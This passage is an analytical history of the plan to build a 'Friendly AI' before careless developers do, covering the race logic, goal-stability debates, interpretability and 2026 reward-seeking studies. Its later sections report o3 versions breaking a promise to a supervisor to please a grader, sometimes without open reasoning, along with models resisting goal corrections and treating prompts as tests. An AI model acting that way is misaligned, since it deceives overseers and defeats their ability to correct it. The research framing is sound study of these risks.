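Within seven months he had changed his mind. In a note added after the Singularity Institute's founding in July 2000, he explained that a private team would now design the seed AI, without open-source development. He thought he understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources. His earlier budget was already small, with about $100,000 needed to start and $300,000 available so that the project could last at least three years.

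This version of the argument had little to do with danger from the AI itself. Yudkowsky wrote about the kind of Singularity people would get, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." If nanotechnology came first, he thought the best response would be to have already designed a "brute-force" seed AI, close to the kind of AI he later warned against. The seed AI would run on the very powerful computers that nanotechnology made possible, and would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through more possibilities.

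Nobody has built the nanotechnology he feared, so a team that had accepted a riskier design to meet his deadline would have taken that risk unnecessarily.

In his 2008 chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, but for a better reason that didn't depend on guessing which technology was closer. A Friendly AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would supply huge computers, which would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build a Friendly one.

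### Could people stop AI from being developed?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that as long as intelligent life survived in the Solar System, someone would eventually code an AI. In 2008 he argued that humanity was unlikely to continue for thousands or millions of years without any mind surpassing the human level. That is hard to dispute over such a long period, but it gives no deadline. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues drew the more limited conclusion that, given the stakes and the uncertainty about dates, plans for reducing the risk should allow for AI arriving in the medium term.

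The most direct alternative to building a safe AI first is to stop everyone from building AI. Eugene Leitl had come to favour a temporary halt by October 2000, to his own surprise. When Atkins objected that there were no "Turing Police", a fictional force that keeps AIs in check, Leitl replied that perhaps there should be. He didn't intend to campaign for one. He said he was no good at politics, and he didn't expect the threat to become relevant for two or three decades.

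Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that bans would probably fail both before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, a breakthrough that convinces politicians and the public that human-level AI is coming. Before it, a government would have to ban the early stages of a technology that people already found useful. It would also need a way to distinguish a harmless program from a step towards AGI, and a workshop of a dozen experts had recently failed to agree on tests for this. After the breakthrough, countries that kept developing AGI would gain an advantage while the others negotiated.

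They also thought a failed ban could be worse than none. If only law-abiding countries stopped, the work would move to "rogue nations", where the first builders might care less about ethics. A secret AI project would also be harder to detect than a nuclear weapons test.

This is a strong argument against expecting a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one against trying to delay development. A partly successful ban could still gain several years, and Goertzel and Pitt accepted that a ban would slow development somewhat. The point about detection is also somewhat weaker now, because the largest training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity.

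Some people who thought AI was inevitable also intended to resist attempts to stop it. In 2000, Yudkowsky planned to oppose regulation and, if that failed, to evade it. He mentioned moving the open-source project to Australia or, if necessary, China.

### Careless builders and dangerous machines

In a draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined researchers adding one working algorithm to another until the program became intelligent. He thought this could lead to catastrophe if the researchers wrongly believed their AI would be friendly. He didn't think their lack of understanding was deadly by itself, because a team that knows it can't build a friendly AI can decide not to run what it has built.

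He compared this with an older mistake. Some early AI researchers had believed, without good reason, that their neural networks would be intelligent, but the programs didn't do much. A team that made the same sort of mistake about friendliness would have a working program, so the mistake would matter far more.

His earlier writing contains a serious objection. In 2000 he thought a transhuman AI would take "more genius than any single breakthrough in human history", and that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough. If he was right, careless teams would pose no danger until somebody understood the problem, because they would fail. The success of training large neural networks has since supported his later view.

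A machine intelligence that emerged unplanned would not necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky's main argument for the danger was that the space of possible minds is enormous, and human minds occupy a tiny part of it. Two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. So an AI's intelligence alone is no reason to assume that it will care about people.

According to Bailey, Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who spoke at the 2007 Singularity Summit, argued that self-improving AIs would tend to use resources efficiently, protect themselves, acquire more resources and look for new possibilities. Whatever its goals, an AI that kept acquiring resources could become a dangerous competitor to humans, even if it bore them no ill will.

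But developers keep designs that behave as intended rather than choosing at random, so even if most possible minds are dangerous, most of those that people build might not be. Goertzel held a similar view in 2000. In a message that Atkins forwarded, he wrote that he had no "big" concerns about AI becoming evil through its own motives, and worried more about evil people using it.

Goertzel had a specific design in mind. A programmer could make a Webmind happier whenever the programs and people it dealt with were happy. He reported that simulations supported his intuition that compassion of this kind would make a community of Webminds more intelligent. Then he found a problem:

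- A selfish program in a compassionate community has an advantage, because the others help it and it doesn't have to help them.
- Other people see this and introduce selfish programs of their own, until the compassionate society dissolves.
- A global authority could admit only compassionate programs, but he thought this "will never work", because nobody owns the Internet.
- Compassionate programs could refuse to deal with selfish ones, but they would have to recognise them, and selfish programs would learn to disguise themselves.

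This is a better argument for danger than Goertzel intended, because it shows how competition could spoil a population of mostly well-designed programs without anyone wanting that result. Still, he expected the outcome to have the same kinds of flaws as human society, hopefully to a lesser degree, which would be far less severe than extinction.

Goertzel and Pitt cite de Garis for the view that a vastly superhuman mind is extremely unlikely to care about human benefit. They also cite Mark Waser for the view that Friendly AI is practically inevitable because greater intelligence brings greater cooperation. Waser's view would make it unnecessary to build a safe AI first, and de Garis's would make it impossible, so the plan is only worth pursuing if the truth lies somewhere between them.

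### Could a careful team finish first?

The institute meant to design its seed AI rather than evolve it. In October 2000 Atkins told Leitl that the institute should be the least of his worries, since it had "no plans at this point" to use evolutionary programming. This ruled out, for the time being, one obvious way of building a system nobody understood, but it also meant the team would have to work out for itself what evolution might have found by trial and error. In 2001 Yudkowsky published his design for benevolent goals.

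According to Alex_Altair's summary in *Creating Friendly AI*, that work already included Yudkowsky's point that better hardware helps people build AI in general more than it helps them build Friendly AI. This gives a careful team a reason to hurry, but also a reason to expect to lose to a careless one. The careless team only has to make an AI that works, while the careful team must also make it safe, and better hardware helps mostly with the part they share. The careful team can finish first only if it starts earlier, has better people or finds a much better method.

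Yudkowsky was counting on a better method, since a seed AI would do much of its own development. But the institute never built one, and companies with far more money and computing power produced today's general-purpose systems by training neural networks.

Even a team in the lead would have to know that its system was safe. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee this, and gave three reasons:

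- A mathematical proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.
- It would need an exact definition of friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to make human morality exact.
- If safety depends on the AI's surroundings, the proof would also need a formal description of the physical world.

The goal was to build AI that was significantly more likely than not to be friendly. That is a low standard for a system that could decide the future of humanity, though it may be the best anyone can reach.

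Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, argued with Yudkowsky about the plan years before writing *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025). In it, Dai maintains that the plan was bad even without the later evidence that making AI safe is very difficult. One of Dai's objections is that a small team aiming for speed and secrecy can't rely on its own checks. In cryptography, researchers publish proofs that a system is secure, and the whole field has an incentive to find mistakes. Even so, people have broken "provably secure" systems years later because a proof relied on a false assumption, for example about what an attacker could do. A secret AI team would be working on a harder and less understood problem with far fewer critics.

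A commenter replied that the team could try to solve the problem and not build the AI if they failed. The commenter also thought that cryptography supports the opposite conclusion, because experts build systems that are probably quite secure, within stated limits. Many people are wrongly confident in their own systems, but that doesn't prove that no expert can know when a system is secure.

Both are right about cryptography, but AI differs from it in a way that favours Dai. Cryptographers have learned from decades of broken systems which assumptions to distrust. A team building the first superintelligence might not survive its first serious mistake, so it would have to learn from weaker systems and hope that the lessons still applied.

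Another commenter defended the plan by comparing it with alternatives such as a large international project, which would still have to decide what was right, might overlook subtle problems and would expose everyone to the risk. The commenter thought such a project would probably do much worse than the institute would have done in 2010. That may be true, but it supports the plan only if somebody was going to build a superintelligence soon anyway.

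### One success or many?

If a careful team succeeds, other teams can still build dangerous systems afterwards. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group doesn't cooperate, and he thought these were usually impossible. A majority strategy requires most developers or countries to behave well. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard but vastly easier than changing global politics.

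A majority strategy can work if a single unsafe AI could do serious damage but not cause a global catastrophe. Most researchers don't want to build a dangerous AI, so once one team discovered how to make a safe one, the rest could learn from it. Laws could require developers to report their safety methods and penalise those whose systems caused harm.

A local strategy depends on what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, in which the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, becomes so powerful that its goals determine what happens to everybody. His example was humans, who got only slightly ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) relied on the same idea, since Good's intelligence explosion could give one AI such a lead.

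Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so he planned for the case in which the first AI must be Friendly. If no jump came, he expected that he could switch to a majority strategy and that the technical work would still be useful. He thought it would be much worse to plan for slow progress and be wrong, because that plan would fail catastrophically if one AI suddenly pulled ahead.

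This is a good argument for doing the research in advance, but a weaker one for building a system that can overpower all others. If progress is gradual, nobody needs such a system, and other developers and governments have good reason to fear the team building it. So far progress has been closer to the gradual case. Several companies have systems of broadly similar ability, and none has used a lead to stop the others.

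It was also unclear how the first system would prevent later ones. Goertzel and Pitt discussed an "AGI Nanny", an AI of at least human intelligence that would monitor the world and forcibly prevent the premature creation of anything much more advanced. It would have no drive to modify itself radically, and would give up control once people understood AI and its ethics well enough. They saw no reason in principle why it couldn't succeed, but they didn't know how it could come to power ethically, what people would do if it behaved unpredictably, or whether it would be easier to build than the self-improving AI it was supposed to hold back.

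Dai considered a more limited intervention, an AI whose only task is to destroy all the graphics processors used to train AI, but pointed out that everybody would start making new ones the next day. To prevent later dangerous systems, the first AI would have to stay in control for a long time or leave behind institutions that could do the job. The longer it stays in control, the more it matters that its builders got its goals right.

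### Starting early in order to go slowly

Goertzel and Pitt also recommended building AGI sooner, because they expected an early start to make progress slower. They thought turning the same ideas into a working system would take longer in 2012 than in 2022 or 2032, since computers, programming languages and algorithms were all improving. The slower pace would leave time to revise ethical theories as the systems developed. If serious work began only when the tools were much better, groups with little interest in ethics could advance quickly by brute force.

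An early start would also leave a smaller hardware overhang, so people would have longer to study the first human-level program before anyone could run thousands of copies.

They didn't think one elite team should do the work, either. They distrusted self-appointed groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. Outsiders could take over a secret project by force, and a member could leave with its secrets. They preferred open-source development, in which many people can look for mistakes. They also suggested that a community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong, but admitted that this might not work against a single AGI in a hard takeoff.

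Starting early also brings forward the day when a careless group can succeed, because serious work on AGI produces better tools and attracts money. Publishing the code makes this worse. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists could copy an open project, but observed that such groups had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already available. They said they couldn't estimate how far this pattern would continue to protect people.

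The advice also depends on people using the extra time to work on ethics and safety. Goertzel and Pitt reported that neither funders nor researchers were doing much of this work. They expected this to change once AGI research showed more exciting practical results, but by their own account, development would already be speeding up by then.

Bailey reached the same conclusion as the institute with a shorter argument. At the 2007 summit he considered a proposal by Bill Joy, formerly chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, that people stop trying to build superhuman AI, and Hughes's suggestion that only governments might own it. Bailey objected that governments can behave like "superhuman psychopaths", and that nobody could permanently prevent dangerous individuals or groups from building AI in secret. In that case, he wrote, everyone should hope for and support the institute's efforts "to create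 friendly AI first".

Bailey's conclusion doesn't follow from those objections alone. A restraint that fails after thirty years still leaves thirty years to learn how to build AI safely. And if someone can always build a dangerous AI in secret, having a friendly one first helps only if it can find and stop the dangerous one, which Bailey assumed it could.

### Where the deadline comes from

Machine intelligence seems likely to emerge extremely slowly from the Internet or from unattended evolution. Yudkowsky argued this about the Internet in 2002. If these were the only dangers, a careful team could spend fifty years on its work and lose almost nothing.

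A deadline measured in years has to come from other developers, which changes the argument for building a safe system first. Unlike an evolving worm, developers can negotiate, read warnings, sign agreements, obey laws and change jobs. They also respond to what rival teams do, so a careful team can't treat the danger as a fixed background risk. Careless developers rarely think of themselves as careless, so a team's good intentions aren't evidence that it should be first.

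More time would also make slower alternatives possible. Dai once suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and trying to delay AI until they grew up and could work on the problem. One commenter answered that existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so more of them might only speed up both. In his chapter, Yudkowsky objects instead that enhancing people would probably take longer than building AI. Both objections may be correct, but the second matters only if the deadline is fairly close.

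An invented example shows how much depends on the deadline. A team can choose a 10-year project with a 60% chance of producing a safe AI, or a 20-year project with an 85% chance. Every year, there is some risk that an unplanned and dangerous AI will appear first. If that risk, the hazard, has a constant rate of *h* a year, the chance of getting through *T* years without one is e⁻ʰᵀ. Multiplying this by the project's chance of being safe gives its overall chance of success:

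| Yearly hazard | 10-year project | 20-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 70% |
| 2% | 49% | 57% |
| 3.5% | 42% | 42% |
| 5% | 36% | 31% |
| 10% | 22% | 12% |

The team should take its time if the hazard is 1% a year and hurry if it is 10%. The two projects are equally good at about 3.5%, which is the natural logarithm of 85/60 divided by the ten extra years. This threshold depends heavily on how much the extra work improves safety. If another decade raised the chance of a safe system only from 60% to 65%, hurrying would be better at any hazard above 0.8%. If it raised the chance from 30% to 85%, hurrying would be better only at a hazard above about 10%.

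Both projects face the hazard of the first decade, so the team's choice between them depends only on how dangerous the second decade, after 2010, will be. Evidence about how likely unplanned AI was in 2000 therefore doesn't settle the matter.

Hurrying also changes who is most likely to cause the disaster. At a hazard of 1% a year, the 10-year project has about a 10% chance of being too late and a 36% chance of producing an unsafe AI itself. For the 20-year project, those chances are 18% and 12%.

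In 2000, Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by about 2010. At a constant rate, that is a hazard of nearly 7% a year. If its arrival meant catastrophe, the 10-year project would have a 30% chance of success and the 20-year project 21%. If his date of 2020 for AI also meant an even chance, the hazard from AI was about 3.5% a year, almost exactly the rate at which the two projects are equally likely to succeed. That figure assumes that any AI another team built would be dangerous. On his figures, the case for hurrying came mostly from nanotechnology.

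These figures were guesses, since nobody had measured the hazard, and experts disagreed widely about when AI would arrive. At the 2007 summit, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss said that AIs would arrive almost certainly within ten years and quite likely within five, while Kurzweil expected them before 2030. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the 2006 draft that AI has no equivalent of the statistics that let people assign a small yearly probability to an asteroid strike, but he thought this made AI more worrying.

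However, being unsure of the hazard is not in itself a reason to hurry. Suppose the team thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Averaging the chances of success gives 38% for the 10-year project and 41% for the 20-year project. The slow project does better even though the average hazard, 5.5%, is well above the level at which the projects are equally likely to succeed, because its advantage at 1% is larger than its disadvantage at 10%.

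The team could do better than either fixed plan if it could reliably tell whether its AI was safe. It would finish after ten years if the design was good enough, which happens 60% of the time, and otherwise work for another ten, raising the chance of a good enough design to 85%. Its chance of success would then be about 75% at a hazard of 1% and 25% at a hazard of 10%, higher than under either fixed plan. A team that wrongly believed it could tell might release an unsafe AI after ten years and have no second decade to correct it.

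## What would make a system understood and safe?

A careful team benefits from extra time only if it can tell a safe design from an unsafe one. To do that it has to understand the system, which can mean four different things:

- Knowing the design, so that the team can say what each part does and how the parts work together.
- Predicting the behaviour, so that the team knows what the system will do in a given situation.
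- Knowing the goals, meaning what the system is trying to achieve, including in situations nobody has tested.
- Knowing that those goals will last when the system changes its own program.

A team can understand a system in some ways and not in others. The engineers who built Deep Blue knew its design and its goal but couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. A dog's owner can often predict what the dog will do while knowing very little about its brain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. As long as the coin was on the right, its makers could predict its behaviour and still be wrong about its goal.

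The fourth kind of knowledge is the hardest to get. An AI might have the top goal of being good to people and be able to rewrite any part of its program. It might then find an edit that would make it a much better scientist by replacing this goal with making as many discoveries as possible. Whether it makes the edit depends on how its goals work, and the outcome differs between the designs that people proposed in the early 2000s.

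### Benevolence as the top goal

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky defined Friendliness as behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, not as a copy of human instincts. He ruled out any method that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such methods would fail in the long term. He also assumed, to be cautious, that people couldn't restrain the AI by force, so safety had to depend on the AI's goals.

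Goertzel (2002) summarised the goal structure in an essay on the morality of AI. Friendliness is the top goal, and every other goal serves it. The AI keeps itself running, for example, because it expects to do more good that way. Programmers set up this structure and then teach the AI what is friendly by interacting with it. They keep it off the Internet until it understands friendliness well enough.

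The programmers don't have to specify every action. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. Given that shared goal and the accident figures, a Friendly traffic controller could work out which side to use.

He expected the goal to last because the AI would judge each change to itself by the goal it already had. In the test case, the AI predicts that its edited version would neglect people. That counts heavily against the edit, and the extra discoveries count in its favour only if they would help people, so the AI refuses the edit.

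This is a good argument about an AI that really works this way, but it depends on the AI predicting the effects of its edits correctly. Suppose each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of damaging the goal without the AI noticing. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the goal is still intact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the AI got better at checking as it became more intelligent, so that the risk started at 1% and halved at every rewrite, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

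The same mechanism would protect a mistake. If the programmers taught the AI a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, it would judge any correction by that wrong idea and refuse it. Yudkowsky saw this and wanted the AI to be sensitive to what its programmers had intended, including when they intended it to stop relying on them. Ideally it would act well even if every programmer had misdefined Friendliness, and would redesign itself if somebody later wrote a better book on the subject. But then the AI couldn't refuse every change to its goals. It would have to distinguish corrections from corruptions, which means knowing what its makers would have wanted if they had thought more clearly.

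### A mind made of designed parts

For any of this to work, the top goal must control what the AI does. Yudkowsky (2002) described the rest of the mind in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper for a book that Goertzel was co-editing. He called intelligence a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another. A person can't chase prey without a heart, even though the heart isn't what does the chasing. Leaving out a part of a mind might likewise stop the whole mind working, not just make it a little less clever.

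Yudkowsky divided the mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He thought a designer could plan several parts together before any of them was useful alone, which evolution can't do. If an eye needed five independent genes and each was present in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five. Evolution therefore has to add parts one at a time, and each must be useful when it appears. Yudkowsky expected a successful project to start with a "complete but imbecilic mind", made of crude versions of all the necessary parts, and improve it from there.

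He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle that would explain intelligence. He thought researchers kept reusing neural networks and evolutionary programming partly because these methods work without the rest of a mind.

A team that built an AI this way would know its design almost automatically, because someone would have planned each part for a purpose. In large language models, training forms the parts, so nobody starts out with a list of what they do. Yudkowsky may still be right that intelligence needs many specialised parts, but he was wrong to expect that people would have to design them.

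### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel had called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", but in his 2002 essay he predicted that the goal structure it described would collapse once the AI began to rewrite itself.

He believed that minds naturally form what he called a dual network. Concepts in it are linked sideways and also form a hierarchy, with the more abstract ones higher up. Control roughly follows the same lines, so the part of a mind that deals with animals in general has some control over the parts that deal with dogs and cats. Values belong to the same network. The objection then goes like this:

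1. The dual network appears throughout mind and nature, and complex systems tend to settle into it.
2. In a dual network, abstract values such as life or happiness come above concrete ones such as being good to humans.
3. Yudkowsky's design puts the concrete value at the top and derives the abstract ones from it.
4. Being good to humans is also an unnatural top value for a mind that is nothing like a human one.
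5. As the AI modifies itself, its values will therefore move towards the natural arrangement, and Friendliness will lose its place.

Goertzel thought starting with the wrong structure came close to "guaranteeing a total upheaval" later. He noted that most people hold human life as a basic value, while how much they value cows varies by person and culture. For an AI whose basic value was life in general, the value of human life might vary in the same way.

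He proposed building in only the most abstract values and teaching the rest, because he thought a complex, self-organising mind might delete any fixed moral rules programmers wrote in, or reinterpret the words. The simplest goal of his new system, Novamente, was to keep a component called a PleasureNode satisfied. Satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of them and preserved old ones that had been useful. Software can measure all of this mathematically, but nobody could write code that recognised human happiness, so teachers would trigger the PleasureNode by hand when the system was with happy people.

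Goertzel said no scientific framework existed for estimating the chance that an AI's goals would change drastically. Yudkowsky apparently thought the chance was fairly low and Goertzel thought it was extremely high, but both were relying on intuition. Goertzel gave the values taught to an AI "at least a prayer of survival".

The disagreement is about whether an AI's goals control the changes it makes to itself. If the AI checks every edit against its top goal, a natural tendency towards some other structure can affect it only through edits that it misjudges. But if its goals are just more patterns in a self-organising system, the system may change in ways they don't control. Goertzel's objection is strong against the second kind of mind, which he had good reason to expect because he was trying to build one.

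His claim about abstract values is weaker. He listed protecting children and valuing oneself among the basic values of humans, and both are concrete. Evolution put them near the top of human minds. This shows that a mind can work well with concrete values, but not that those values would survive self-modification, because people can't rewrite their brains.

Goertzel's design also does badly in the test case. An AI that takes pleasure in new patterns, and has learned kindness to humans as a lesser value, has good reason to accept an edit that makes it a better scientist. Its most basic values would survive the edit, as Goertzel hoped, but they wouldn't protect humans.

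### Training machines on human happiness

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted human happiness to be the machine's reward. In 2001 he proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values.

Yudkowsky criticised this in his 2008 chapter on global risks. A program that has learned from pictures of smiling people may score a tiny molecular model of a smiling face as highly as a real smiling person. If a superintelligence used those scores as its values, it might fill the galaxy with such models. The program could still pass every test its makers gave it, because no test would include an object that only a superintelligence could make.

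By then Hibbard had answered an earlier version of the objection, in which the machines make huge numbers of smiling dolls. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he called it absurd to suppose that people could recognise humans and their happiness better than a superintelligent machine. He wanted machines to keep relearning what counts as a human and as an expression of happiness, as people do with one another.

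He had also become more specific about the kind of happiness he meant. He said machines should value people's long-term satisfaction with life by giving future happiness a large weight. Suppose a drug gives someone 10 units of happiness today but reduces their happiness by 1 unit a day for the next 30 days. If each day counts half as much as the day before, the drug scores about +9 and the machine provides it. If each day counts 99% as much as the day before, the drug scores about −16 and the machine withholds it.

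Hibbard added rules for particular dangers. The machine should help the least happy people first. It should keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible level of happiness, so that killing incurably miserable people wouldn't count as an improvement. It should add to its own computers only when it expected a net gain in human happiness. These rules are sensible, but each one deals with a failure that somebody had already thought of.

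He is right that the machine would know dolls aren't people. But it might not act on that knowledge if its goal were a high score from the part of its program that recognises happiness. Yudkowsky had run into a similar difficulty in 2001, when he considered a sceptic's story in which an AI turns the whole Solar System into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. He replied that the story works only because everyone hearing it can see that this is unfriendly, and that an AI with the same understanding could see it too. Both answers require the machine's understanding to guide its choices, but a machine can understand something without acting on it.

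Hibbard's machine would probably refuse to become a heartless scientist, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky's. It would be more dangerous for the machine to edit the part of itself that recognises happiness. A machine that wants a high score would have a strong reason to make that part count dolls as people, while one that wants people to be happy would have no reason to. Hibbard didn't explain how rewarding a machine for human happiness would reliably make it want people to be happy rather than want a high score.

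### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel turned from the institute's design to its reason for wanting one, in a blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel complained that the institute had never set out a careful argument for this, so he assembled one from what its members had said:

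1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon develop into something with little respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the takeoff began with a provably Friendly design, the resulting AI would probably not respect people's right to exist.

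He accepted that a disaster of this kind was possible, but didn't think anyone had shown it was likely, since nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. He wasn't convinced that a humanlike set of values would break down so easily, and he doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. He thought researchers should build early systems such as artificial toddlers, study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results.

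The institute's side had replies to much of this. Yudkowsky had defended the second claim in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind with nearly every human value except a dislike of boredom. Such a mind might find one perfect experience and repeat it forever. In *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the institute gave a version of the argument that doesn't rely on random minds. They argued that a very powerful machine would pursue the goals its makers actually gave it, and that people find it extremely hard to say exactly what they want.

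Goertzel was right about random minds, and the reply by Muehlhauser and Helm is better because it leaves them out. But the reply still doesn't show that disaster is very likely. It assumes a machine that pursues one exact goal with enormous power. Developers might build something less single-minded, or notice an error in the goal while the machine was still weak.

Goertzel's experiments would also provide some evidence about the test case. Researchers could offer the edit to an early AI 300 times, in varied circumstances. If it refused every time, they could be about 95% confident that it would accept less than 1% of the time under similar conditions. That estimate might not hold for a more intelligent AI, which might recognise the offer as a test or have more to gain from accepting.

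### What researchers can read inside a model

AI companies now have early systems of the kind Goertzel wanted to study, although they aren't much like toddlers. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what happens inside these systems. They often start with the network's neurons, small units that each combine many incoming numbers into one number, called the neuron's activation.

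For years, most neurons in neural networks seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how well a person could interpret the neurons of a small language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model to separate the concepts.

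In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

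Many of the apparently unrelated functions turned out to have developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was random.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the remaining 2 to 4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles that nobody understands yet.

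In November, Anthropic published related results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two subjects with little in common, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were more spread out, so researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong, though those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

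Reading single neurons is still far from following what a model does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter much at any moment. In one model they kept the 320 most active of every 4,096 neurons and switched off the others, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold, so a researcher has many more neurons to follow in the larger models.

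Developers therefore know the layout of the network and every step of the training, since they chose both, but they are still learning what many of the individual neurons do. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the methods for studying neurons work on the companies' unpublished designs. Developers also couldn't read a model's goals off a list of what each neuron does, because whether a model will keep a promise, for example, depends on how a great many neurons act together over many steps.

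### Motives that nobody intended

Testing a model many times makes its behaviour fairly predictable in situations like the tests. Researchers have much less evidence about how it will behave in other situations, and it may also have abilities that nobody foresaw. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the training tasks drove what the agents pursued afterwards, whether or not the designer had those features in mind.

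A system can also behave predictably but have the wrong motive. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts, a program called a grader usually scores the model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so no ordinary test can tell them apart.

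So the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote a large set of false documents which said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In a second set they reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.
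4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

They could have described the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often notice such things. When they tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

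| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version was honest depended largely on what it thought would earn a reward. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers across 14 sets of coding tasks, even on matters as trivial as which kind of quotation marks to use. This behavior developed while OpenAI was training the model to be good at its work, though nobody there had set out to teach it.

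Reading the model's written reasoning would have caught only some of this behaviour. In tests designed to detect it, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without reasoning openly about the grader.

These results don't describe the o3 that the public used, which had safety training, and they may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models' training differed in many ways, and nobody yet knows which differences matter.

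Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for investigating such questions by measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at first.

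Training on varied tasks can favor general habits over tricks that work on only one kind of task. As an invented example, suppose a model goes through 1,000 training episodes, and each success makes the habit behind it 1% more likely relative to other habits. If all the episodes are the same kind of task, a trick for that task and a general habit of pleasing the grader grow equally, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. If the episodes are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each trick works only ten times and grows by about 10%, while the general habit works every time and grows about 20,000-fold. Real training is much messier, but developers do want variety, because it also makes models more useful.

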